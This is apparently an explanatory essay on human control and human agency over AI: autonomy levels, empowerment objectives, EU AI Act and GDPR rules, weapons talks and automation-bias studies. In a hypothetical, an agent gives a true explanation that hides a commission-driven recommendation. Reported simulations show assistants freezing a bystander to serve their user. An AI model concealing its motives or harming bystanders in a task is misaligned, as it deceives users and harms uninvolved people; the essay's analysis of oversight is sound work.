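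The stage at which the tuner checks an agent's work affects which errors she can catch. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. If the tuner approves "pay the suppliers on Friday", she won't see that one account number is wrong. If she confirms each payment, she may see the number but not notice that the payments together leave her short of rent. She may also miss errors if she reads the log later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps.

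### Can people have both high automation and high control?

In the designs so far, giving the tuner more control seems to mean that the agent does less on its own. Engineers have long seen automation and control as a trade-off. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks this list misled designers. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so a product can score high on both. His example is a phone camera, which sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture, previews it, and can touch the screen to focus somewhere else.

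He also compares four ways of giving a hospital patient pain relief:

- A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control.
- An automated pump chooses doses from sensor data, but sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels.
- A simple trigger lets the patient ask for a dose, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes to prevent an overdose.
- Shneiderman's preferred pump has a trigger too, but uses machine learning to choose a suitable dose and explains to the patient why there is a limit. Hospital staff monitor hundreds of these pumps from a control centre.

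Even the last pump blocks a patient's requests for too much morphine. Shneiderman approves of this because he thinks people can have too much control as well as too little. He also allows exceptions for airbags, which have to act before anyone could decide, and for activities such as playing the piano or baking for pleasure, which people want to do themselves.

Shneiderman's interest in control comes from a concern for agency. In a 1997 debate, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab wanted software agents that take the initiative based on the user's interests. Shneiderman (2021) recalls in *Human-Centered AI* that he argued instead for giving users understanding and control "to preserve human agency". But his example of an older person's kitchen shows that someone can control a machine that reduces their agency. He says a robot that clears the table and fills the dishwasher would erode the person's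 agency, and proposes a small dishwasher built into or beside the table. The robot might obey every command, so his complaint can't be about control. The effect on agency also depends on the person, since someone whose hands shake too much to lift a plate may gain more from the robot than from the small dishwasher.

The journal that published the 2021 essay printed two responses under the title *Maintaining Control Over AI*. Both supported the essay and proposed further steps. One called for organisations to assess an AI system's likely effects before using it, and for public reports on the results. The other proposed that design start from human values and involve users and other affected people. Neither disputed that high automation and high control are compatible.

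Older research on automation poses a more serious challenge. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) describes the "ironies of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983: as automation increases, operators pay less attention and then find it harder to take over in an emergency. Shneiderman acknowledges that keeping operators skilled and vigilant remains difficult.

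The phone camera largely avoids them because the user sees the result at once and can easily take another picture, whereas an error in the tuner's tax return might come to light two years later. The case for compatibility is strongest when feedback is quick and mistakes are easy to undo. It also depends on how much control people ask for. Shneiderman counts lifts as a success, but a passenger chooses the floor and very little else, which is enough control in a lift but hardly enough over someone's savings.

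### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, even as models improve. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role and illustrates them with one agent that has the same model and tools at every level. In the example, the user asks the agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

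| Level | User's role | Who does the research | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user, with searches and summaries from the agent on request | Runs the whole project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both, after dividing up the work | Edits the plan or takes over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, which asks the user for advice and preferences | Pauses it and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
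| 4 | Approver | The agent, which asks only when it is stuck or needs consent | Approves, refuses or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | The agent alone | Reads the logs or uses an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues distinguish an AI system's autonomy from the system's own agency, meaning its capacity to form an intention, in a loose sense, and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent that can browse the web and run code but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

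Distinguishing agency from autonomy gives designers two ways to make an agent safer. They could reduce the agency of the tuner's agent by removing its power to borrow, or reduce its autonomy by making it wait for her approval. If she tends to approve things without reading them, removing the power is the better protection.

A higher level of autonomy doesn't always reduce the user's agency. Feng and colleagues recommend the first two levels for people who want to learn or practise a skill, and they worry that approvers at level 4 will stop paying attention. But the tuner might be happy to have an agent handle her invoices at level 5 and her prices at level 2. Some tasks may also be so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse, which is one of the few reasons Feng and colleagues give for building level 5 agents.

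They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. Testers would first let the agent work alone, then gradually add human help until it reached a set standard. This test seems to confuse how capable an agent is with how independently it is designed to run, which they wanted to separate. An incompetent agent built to run without supervision would need a lot of help to pass, so the test would give it a low level even though it would still run unsupervised in use. A certifier should also test whether the agent waits for its user.

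### Letting AI do the work while people judge it

In a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Lu and Ding propose dividing the work into two layers. AI systems have *operative agency*, meaning they carry out the task. People have *evaluative agency*, meaning they verify the result, steer the system, and substitute their own decision when necessary. The division is meant to avoid treating the AI as a simple machine or reducing the person to approving whatever it produces.

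The proposal relies on answers often being easier to check than to find. Suppose the tuner's agent goes through 400 receipts and reports that two are duplicates. She can compare those two in a minute. But confirming that there isn't another pair could take her all afternoon, so checking saves much less work when the agent may have left something out. She also couldn't quickly check whether she should accept the concert hall's offer.

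Zhu and colleagues also want AI systems to explain their outputs by citing outside criteria that human experts understand. They think such explanations are enough for meaningful oversight, and often better than an account of what happened inside the model. If the agent claims the tuner's van as a business expense, it can point to the tax rule and her mileage records, and an accountant can check both without knowing anything about neural networks.

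Such an explanation can be true and still conceal the reason for a choice. Suppose the agent's explanation for recommending a savings account is that it pays 4% interest, but another bank also pays 4%, and the first bank pays the agent's maker a commission. The tuner could verify the interest rate and never discover why the agent preferred that bank. Outside criteria are useful for finding ordinary mistakes, but they are not enough for people who want control because they can't verify a system's aims.

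People also need to keep up their skills. The tuner can substitute her own decision only if she is able to make one, which is a good reason to let her draft her own prices now and then.

### What workers want

Designers could ask people how involved they want to be. Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents* surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations about their own tasks, and asked 52 AI experts to assess the same kinds of work. In July 2025, the lab released the resulting database, which covers 844 tasks. The study's Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where a task needs no human involvement, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where human involvement is essential.

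Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after considering job losses and reduced enjoyment. Their most common reason, chosen in 69.4% of favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, however, they favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks. Workers' main concern was a lack of trust in AI, ahead of fear of losing their jobs.

Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most commonly preferred level H3. On 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought the technology required, and on 16.4% they wanted two levels more.

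This gap gives developers a reason not to automate everything they can, but it doesn't show how much agency people would lose if they did. Someone may want to stay involved because the work is interesting, or because they need the salary. Despite its name, the scale measures involvement, and a clerk who approves forms all day is heavily involved but has little agency. The expert ratings will also go out of date as AI improves, though people's reasons for wanting to do a task may stay the same.

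The preferred level varied a lot between tasks in the same occupation. This is a reason to let the tuner set an agent's autonomy for each task rather than once for everything it does.

### Empowerment as a training objective

Some researchers want to train AI systems to increase people's agency directly. They use a quantity called *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. In simplified notation, a person's empowerment in situation *s* is

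E(*s*) = max I(A; S′ | *s*), where I(A; S′ | *s*) = H(S′ | *s*) − H(S′ | A, *s*).

A is the person's action, or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among actions.

Suppose the tuner can spend next Saturday in eight ways, and each choice reliably leads to a different outcome. If she chose at random, an observer would start with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, and learning her choice would remove all of it, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If her agent accepts a booking that rules out half of the outcomes, her empowerment falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all eight outcomes remain possible but which one occurs is random whatever she does, learning her choice doesn't reduce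 the observer's uncertainty, and her empowerment is zero.

An assistant can try to increase the number of outcomes a person can reach without knowing which one the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. The robot opens the fourth door and one of those two, because opening the rest would not let the person reach anywhere new.

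Du and colleagues compared this approach with guessing the person's goal, in a small simulated grid where four blocks trapped a person in the centre. An assistant that guessed the goal from only two candidates, one of them correct, succeeded every time, and the person took 2.57 steps on average. When it treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the real goal. The empowering assistant always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps. A simpler version of the method also helped real people land a simulated spacecraft.

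In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the result while typing predictable code, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To train the assistant, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation in existing programs was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose probability was above a chosen threshold.

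In their study with 18 people, that threshold was one in 16. A continuation could include three 50-50 choices, with a combined probability of one in eight, but not a fourth. The assistant could therefore still make a few small decisions for the programmer.

Participants preferred this assistant to an ordinary one 78% of the time. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted. But its suggestions were only about half as long, so people may just have liked a less intrusive assistant. They used each assistant for 15 minutes on a programming puzzle, which is too short to show how it would affect their skills.

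### When helping one person limits another

Increasing one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which leaves the manager with more flexibility and everybody else with less. The manager could stop the assistant at any time but has no reason to, and the colleagues have no way to stop it.

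They tested this in simulated five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if it left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant would have. The table shows how often this happened in 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

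| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowering assistant assumed the bystander would keep moving when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. For the most powerful assistants, empowerment was much safer than goal inference, though it still harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of layouts.

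Some of this harm appears only in comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. A random assistant would sometimes have freed them by accidentally moving the box. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander, this one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. No formula can determine how much the user should give up, and a real assistant may not know who all the bystanders are or what they can do.

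### Do more reachable states mean more agency?

People who can reach more states often have more agency. A person with the key to a locked room has more agency than one without it, even if both stay inside. But the number of reachable states doesn't reflect what those states are worth. A choice of eight cereal brands gives a shopper 3 bits of empowerment, while the choice between staying in a bad marriage and leaving it gives only 1. Halving someone's options always reduces empowerment by exactly 1 bit, so losing 400 of 800 options counts the same as losing the only alternative.

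People also use their agency to close off options. Suppose the tuner wants to spend two years as an apprentice restoring harpsichords, which would rule out most of her other plans. An agent that maximized her reachable states would have a reason to steer her away from it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which also trains assistants with this objective, describes such conflicts as perhaps the main risk of the approach.

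True empowerment is hard to calculate, so Yang and colleagues and Ellis and colleagues use a shortcut called *effective empowerment*, which drops the maximum and is based only on how the person actually behaves. Someone who always does the same thing then scores zero, however many alternatives they have, because their actions carry no information. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could notice when a person would predictably take an action and take it for them. That is welcome for routine code, but if the tuner phones her mother every Sunday, she would not want an agent to make the call for her, even though it is about as predictable as anything she does.

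The number of reachable states is more useful as a warning than as something to maximize. The tuner's agent could tell her that the apprenticeship would rule out four of her eight plans for next year, and then help her apply.

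## How the two goals change law and policy

The piano tuner can change her agent's settings or cancel the service, but people who need state benefits cannot choose the software that assesses them, so their protection has to come from law. Suppose a cleaner applies for housing benefit after one of her two jobs ended in March. The agency's software compares her application with tax records that still show the job, calculates that her income is too high, and refuses her.

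A lawmaker who puts human control first will want officials to be able to see what the software is doing, reject its results and stop it. A lawmaker who puts human agency first will ask whether the cleaner can find out why the agency refused, explain about the lost job, get the decision changed, and pay her rent in the meantime. European Union (EU) law has both kinds of rules, but the main ones on control do not apply yet.

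### Article 14 and the case handler

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. As *Recital 58* of the Act explains, claimants typically depend on these benefits and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

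- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The article is titled "Human oversight", but its last two items are powers of control. In the cleaner's case, a handler would need to know that tax records can be months out of date and be able to grant the benefit anyway.

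Under Article 26, the agency must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell applicants that it uses the system, and it must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk.

The requirement about automation bias is the hardest to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, points out that the Act places this duty on the supplier and does too little about how design and context cause the bias. If a handler has to clear 120 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has less than four minutes for each. The supplier can put a warning on her screen but can't give her more time. It is far easier for an inspector to check that the warning exists than to check whether she is aware of the bias when she clicks "refuse".

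An agency can't escape these rules by having a person make the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The Commission's *Essential Services* page lists high-risk examples, including software that only recommends a decision on unemployment benefit to a case handler and a chatbot that answers a handler's legal questions about a particular claim. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the handler reviews them. This distinction may be hard to apply, since the cleaner's income is also a fact, and getting it wrong was enough to refuse her.

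As of December 2026, no benefits agency has to comply with Article 14. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply to benefits software from 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market by then, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly. This grace period covers every unit of the same model, so an agency could apparently buy a copy in 2029 of a system first sold in 2027 and not have to comply until August 2030.

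### Human control over weapons

Many people want stricter human control over weapons than over benefits software, because people can appeal a benefits decision but not an air strike. Autonomous weapons use sensor readings to select and attack targets, without a human choosing each one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for such weapons only if they have meaningful human control over them.

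Governments have discussed human control of weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Early in 2026 the draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 states had agreed on basic elements on 4 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, the chair of the expert group told a later meeting that these elements include requirements for control and human judgement, and for people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. The group left open whether any of this should become binding.

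The same transcript shows that the agreement settled little. Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria and the campaigners wanted to start negotiating a protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate one.

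The conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Existing laws of war still apply to these weapons, but the talks have not produced a treaty that requires meaningful human control.

A benefits law on the Russian model would require human control and let each agency define it. One agency might have a handler examine every refusal, another might look at a page of statistics once a month, and both would comply. Article 14 is more demanding because it lists what an overseer must be able to do.

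The two cases also differ in what people can put right afterwards. If the agency wrongly refuses the cleaner, it can pay her the arrears, so rights that begin after the decision help her a lot, though less if her landlord evicts her before it pays.

### Article 22 and the claimant

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, approaches automated decisions from the perspective of the person affected. With limited exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The glossary entry on agency from Rutgers University's AI Ethics Lab lists the safeguards that organisations must provide when they do make such decisions: the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

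The right to express a view would probably help the cleaner most. A handler who reopened her file would see an income figure that matches the tax records and might confirm the refusal in good faith, because only the cleaner knows that the job has ended. Once she has told the agency, human intervention means that somebody with the power to change the decision considers what she said, and contesting the decision means that the agency has to reconsider it.

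Her position is weaker than this list suggests. Article 22 allows automated decisions in three situations: when a contract requires them, when the person explicitly consents, and when EU or national law authorises them. It lists the three safeguards only for the first two. A benefits agency will usually rely on national law, which must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, so the cleaner's exact rights depend on which measures her parliament chose. She can probably also use the ordinary appeal procedure for benefits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

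The word "solely" is a bigger problem, because Article 22 no longer applies if a handler reviews each refusal and really decides, whereas Article 14 applies either way. An agency can therefore remove some of the claimant's rights by adding a person to the process. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply if a handler follows almost every recommendation, but the cleaner would have to find out how the handler works before she could argue this.

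### How the two became one requirement

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of the seven requirements was "human agency and oversight". On agency, the guidelines recommended that people understand AI systems well enough to make their own informed decisions about them, and be able to challenge them where possible. They treated the right in Article 22 of the GDPR as central to this. On oversight, they described three arrangements: a person takes part in every decision, monitors the system as it runs, or decides whether and how to use it.

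Putting human agency and oversight under one heading made sense, since the cleaner can hardly challenge a refusal that nobody at the agency can reverse. But the shared heading also made it easy to assume that oversight would ensure human agency. In the AI Act, lawmakers gave oversight its own detailed article but addressed human agency in scattered provisions, some weaker than the guidelines had recommended.

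| Rule | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on purely automated decisions | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A ban on some harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people | Since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support for staff to learn about AI | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the decision | On paper, since 2 August 2026 |
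| AI Act, Article 26 | Notice that the agency uses AI, and a competent overseer | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Software that an overseer can understand, override and stop | From 2 December 2027 |

Article 5 protects people's ability to form their own intentions. It would prohibit a chatbot that used manipulative techniques to make the cleaner drop a justified appeal, if this was likely to cause her significant harm. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the Digital Omnibus, they only have to take measures to help staff develop it, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

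The new right in Article 86 would help the cleaner most. It lets people who are seriously affected by a decision ask the agency for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers any decision that uses the output of a high-risk system, such as benefits software, so it still applies when a handler has signed the decision. If the agency tells her that it counted income from two jobs, she will know what went wrong.

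It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone it, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, partly because an equivalent right in the GDPR overshadows it. Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation but no power to change the result. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If an agency told the cleaner only that "income data contributed to the outcome", she would not know what to dispute.

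The broader recommendation, that AI should support people's ability to make their own choices, remains mainly in the Act's recitals. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

### Agency beyond a single decision

The UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, looks at a much longer period than the moment of refusal discussed so far. The UNDP measures development by people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be, a concept that comes largely from the economist Amartya Sen. The report argues that AI's effect on development depends more on people's choices about it than on the technology. It recommends building an economy in which AI complements workers, steering innovation towards that purpose, and investing in the capabilities people will need.

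A government that took this view would care whether the refusal was correct, but also what the benefits system as a whole enables claimants to do. Two people may receive the same payment and be in very different positions, because one can fill in an online form and the other has to ask a neighbour. The agency could use AI to find people who are missing out on support and help them apply. The European Commission describes a similar system that matches people anonymously with suitable services and pre-fills their applications, and treats it as outside the AI Act's high-risk rules on benefits. The Act allows agencies to build such a system but doesn't require it, so a lawmaker who wants one will have to fund it.

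The capabilities approach is harder to turn into enforceable duties. A court can decide whether the agency let the cleaner state her case, but it can't easily decide whether the agency has expanded her capabilities enough. Governments have always had to make that sort of judgement through budgets and elections.

*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position on oversight. Its recommendations come from a researchers' workshop at Marbach Castle in Germany, and no government has adopted them as policy. The participants called oversight necessary but not sufficient for sustaining meaningful agency. They also wanted AI that complements teachers and pupils, the competence to know when to trust or challenge it, and institutions designed to support people's intentions.

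The report also says that oversight can reduce agency, for instance through excessive monitoring, and that automation can increase agency even when nobody oversees the task. If AI writes routine feedback on essays, a teacher can spend the time saved helping pupils use that feedback. Similarly, if software approved simple benefits claims, handlers would have time to telephone people like the cleaner before refusing their claims.

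School exists partly to make pupils more competent, so it can reasonably teach them to question AI. But the cleaner claiming help with her rent shouldn't have to become an expert on the agency's software to get it.

### RAND's four recommendations in a benefits office

Moon and Boudreaux, whose RAND model counts the decisive coalitions that include people, make four policy recommendations. They intend these for areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure, but a regulator could try applying each recommendation to the benefits agency.

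**Agency evaluations** would test how a system changes human decision-making, in addition to the usual tests of capability, safety and alignment. The regulator could give the same 1,000 old applications to two comparable groups of handlers, one working without the software and the other with its recommendations. If the first group refuses 200 and the second refuses 260, the software has probably altered at least 60 outcomes. The regulator would then need to investigate the cases on which the groups differ to find out which group was right. It should also check which choices the software offers. Offering only "grant" and "refuse" would be agenda control on a small scale, because it leaves out "ask for a recent payslip", the option that would have helped the cleaner.

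**Human participation thresholds** would set a minimum human presence in important decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already sets one for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. There is no such number for benefits. A regulator could require a handler's agreement to every refusal and let the software approve claims alone, since claimants rarely object to approval. The threshold should also cover demands for repayment, because claimants may object when an agency approves a claim by mistake and later wants the money back. It should also specify a minimum time per file, because an agency could otherwise meet the threshold with a handler who has only four minutes for each one.

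**Monitoring of coalitions** over time is meant to detect losses that would otherwise be too gradual to notice. Suppose handlers take part in every refusal in the first year, 90% in the second and 70% in the third, as managers become more confident in the software. Each change might look reasonable to whoever approves it. The regulator could require annual figures, but these depend on records. Under Article 26, an agency must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is long enough to investigate a recent complaint but too short to reveal a trend over five years.

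**Tests of reversibility** would check whether the agency could go back to human decisions. Handlers could work without the software for a week, preferably on copies of old files, because a real shutdown would harm claimants. If 400 claims arrive each day and the agency's 25 handlers can each decide 10 without help, the backlog will grow by 150 claims a day and reach 750 by Friday. The regulator would then know how many extra handlers the agency needs on call, and whether the current ones still know the eligibility rules.

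All four recommendations are feasible, and existing law probably lacks reversibility the most, but none gives the cleaner any power. Moon and Boudreaux focus on collective agency, and their model counts a case handler as human participation. An agency could have a handler in every decisive coalition and pass its reversibility test without ever letting a claimant speak. The recommendations would complement Article 22, and a legislature that adopted only one would leave either the institution or the individual unprotected.

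### What is legal oversight for?

Lawmakers have asked for human overseers without always deciding what the overseers should achieve. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026), Goldenfein finds three purposes in the literature for overseeing AI and automated decision-making (ADM): improving the system's performance, upholding human agency, and making somebody responsible. He argues that oversight falls short on all three. On his reading, studies consistently indicate that overseers do not improve performance, that oversight cannot subordinate automation to human agency, and that it makes people responsible for things they should not answer for. The evidence against overseers may be less uniform than he suggests, but distinguishing the three purposes would still be useful.

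If the purpose is performance, success is measured by how many wrong decisions the agency makes. Connecting the software to up-to-date payroll data might prevent more wrong refusals than hiring overseers, and a lawmaker interested only in accuracy should accept that solution. Article 14's stated aim is of this kind, because oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

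If the goal is human agency, lawmakers have to specify whose agency they mean. An overseer who can reject the software's output has more agency than one who can't. But a cleaner affected by that output benefits only if the overseer listens to her, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require the overseer to have any contact with her.

If the purpose is responsibility, it should fall on the people with power over the process, which is close to what the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires. The handler's name at the bottom of the letter seems to make her responsible, but the managers chose the software and set the target of 120 files a day. Blaming her for a mistake she had four minutes to find would hold the wrong person responsible and leave the managers free to set the same target next year.

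Goldenfein also objects to treating all oversight as the same. He distinguishes laws that require a person as the final decision-maker, as a system's operator, or as an input to a supply chain. The handler who signs refusals is a final decision-maker. A technician who watches for faults across thousands of claims is an operator. An input to the supply chain might be a contractor's employee who corrects scanned documents before the software reads them. That employee could cause a wrong refusal by misreading a single digit, but has no authority to prevent wrong refusals.

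He concludes that organisations use oversight rules as a management tool, to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. The benefits agency, for example, could add one handler without making the cleaner any better off. The handler would let the agency meet its duty to appoint an overseer, argue that Article 22 no longer applies, and blame an employee when something goes wrong.

### Where the duties conflict

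Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so involving a human in the decision can take away a claimant's rights under it. Lawmakers could remove this conflict between human control and human agency by giving people the same rights whenever software has substantially influenced a decision.

Other conflicts would remain even with better drafting, because a person who can override the software also has power over the claimant. Even if the records showed the cleaner's correct income and the software approved her claim, a prejudiced handler could refuse it. Humans would have strong control of the system, but she would need protection from the handler, such as written reasons and an independent appeal.

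Human control also takes time. If a handler has to confirm every decision, including approvals, and this adds three weeks, someone who is clearly entitled to a payment may miss rent while waiting for a review that was unlikely to change the decision. A lawmaker concerned with agency would automate easy approvals so that handlers have more time for refusals. One concerned with control might hesitate, because a faulty automated system could wrongly pay thousands of claims before anyone noticed.

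Overseers also need information. To check the cleaner's file properly, a handler may want her bank statements, tenancy agreement and perhaps medical records. Knowing more about her helps the agency detect mistakes but also gives it more power over her. Supporters of personal autonomy should admit that limiting what handlers may see will let some errors through.

### Where they coincide

The right to contest a decision also improves control, because claimants know things that the overseers don't. Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 people a year, and 300 of those refusals count jobs that have already ended. An inspector who checks a random 1% of refusals will see about three of the faulty files, and each will look correct, because the software has read the records accurately. If one in ten of the affected people contests the decision, the agency will receive 30 complaints about the same fault.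 These are much stronger evidence of a problem, if somebody at the agency reads them together. The complaints will still under-represent people who are too ill or too discouraged to complain.

Explanations also serve both goals. A handler who must interpret the software's output and a claimant who wants to dispute it need much of the same information, such as which income the software counted and how old the record was. Once a supplier can show this to one, showing it to the other adds little cost.

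Both goals depend above all on the agency's staff. Article 26 may require the agency to suspend its software, and people who are entitled to human intervention need someone who can make the decision properly. The same handlers can do both jobs if they know the eligibility rules, have time to apply them and are allowed to disagree with the software's output. An agency that has dismissed them could still suspend the software, but it would have nobody to decide the cleaner's claim.

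## Does a human overseer control the system?

A benefits handler who can reverse a refusal controls the system only if she also notices when something is wrong, has time to act, and knows enough to do better than the machine. Many control policies require the authority to intervene and assume that it amounts to control. Researchers have tested drivers, doctors, scientists and ordinary computer users on the other three conditions and found that they often fall short, although some of the best-known results are weaker than they first appear.

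### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A driver with both hands on the wheel is better placed to intervene than most overseers. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars, in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

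Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither these nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the duty to supervise it prevented the crashes. The drivers could monitor the car and intervene, but some apparently didn't understand that they needed to. Most drivers avoided the obstacle, but 28% did not, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a brake. The result also suggests that awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires of overseers, is weak protection by itself.

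Supervising a system can also make people slower to react. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that, in a simulator, drivers supervising automation began to respond to hazards later, and closer to a collision, than drivers steering for themselves.

### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow a warning that is wrong. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors around 55% of the time, even though they had the information to catch them.

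In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe a broader habit they call "cognitive surrender", in which people stop reasoning about a problem and adopt the AI's answer as their own. Using a calculator for one step of a problem is different, because the person is still reasoning about the problem. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people.

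The participants answered seven questions that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation each time.

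People who worked alone got 45.8% of the answers right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the questions and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

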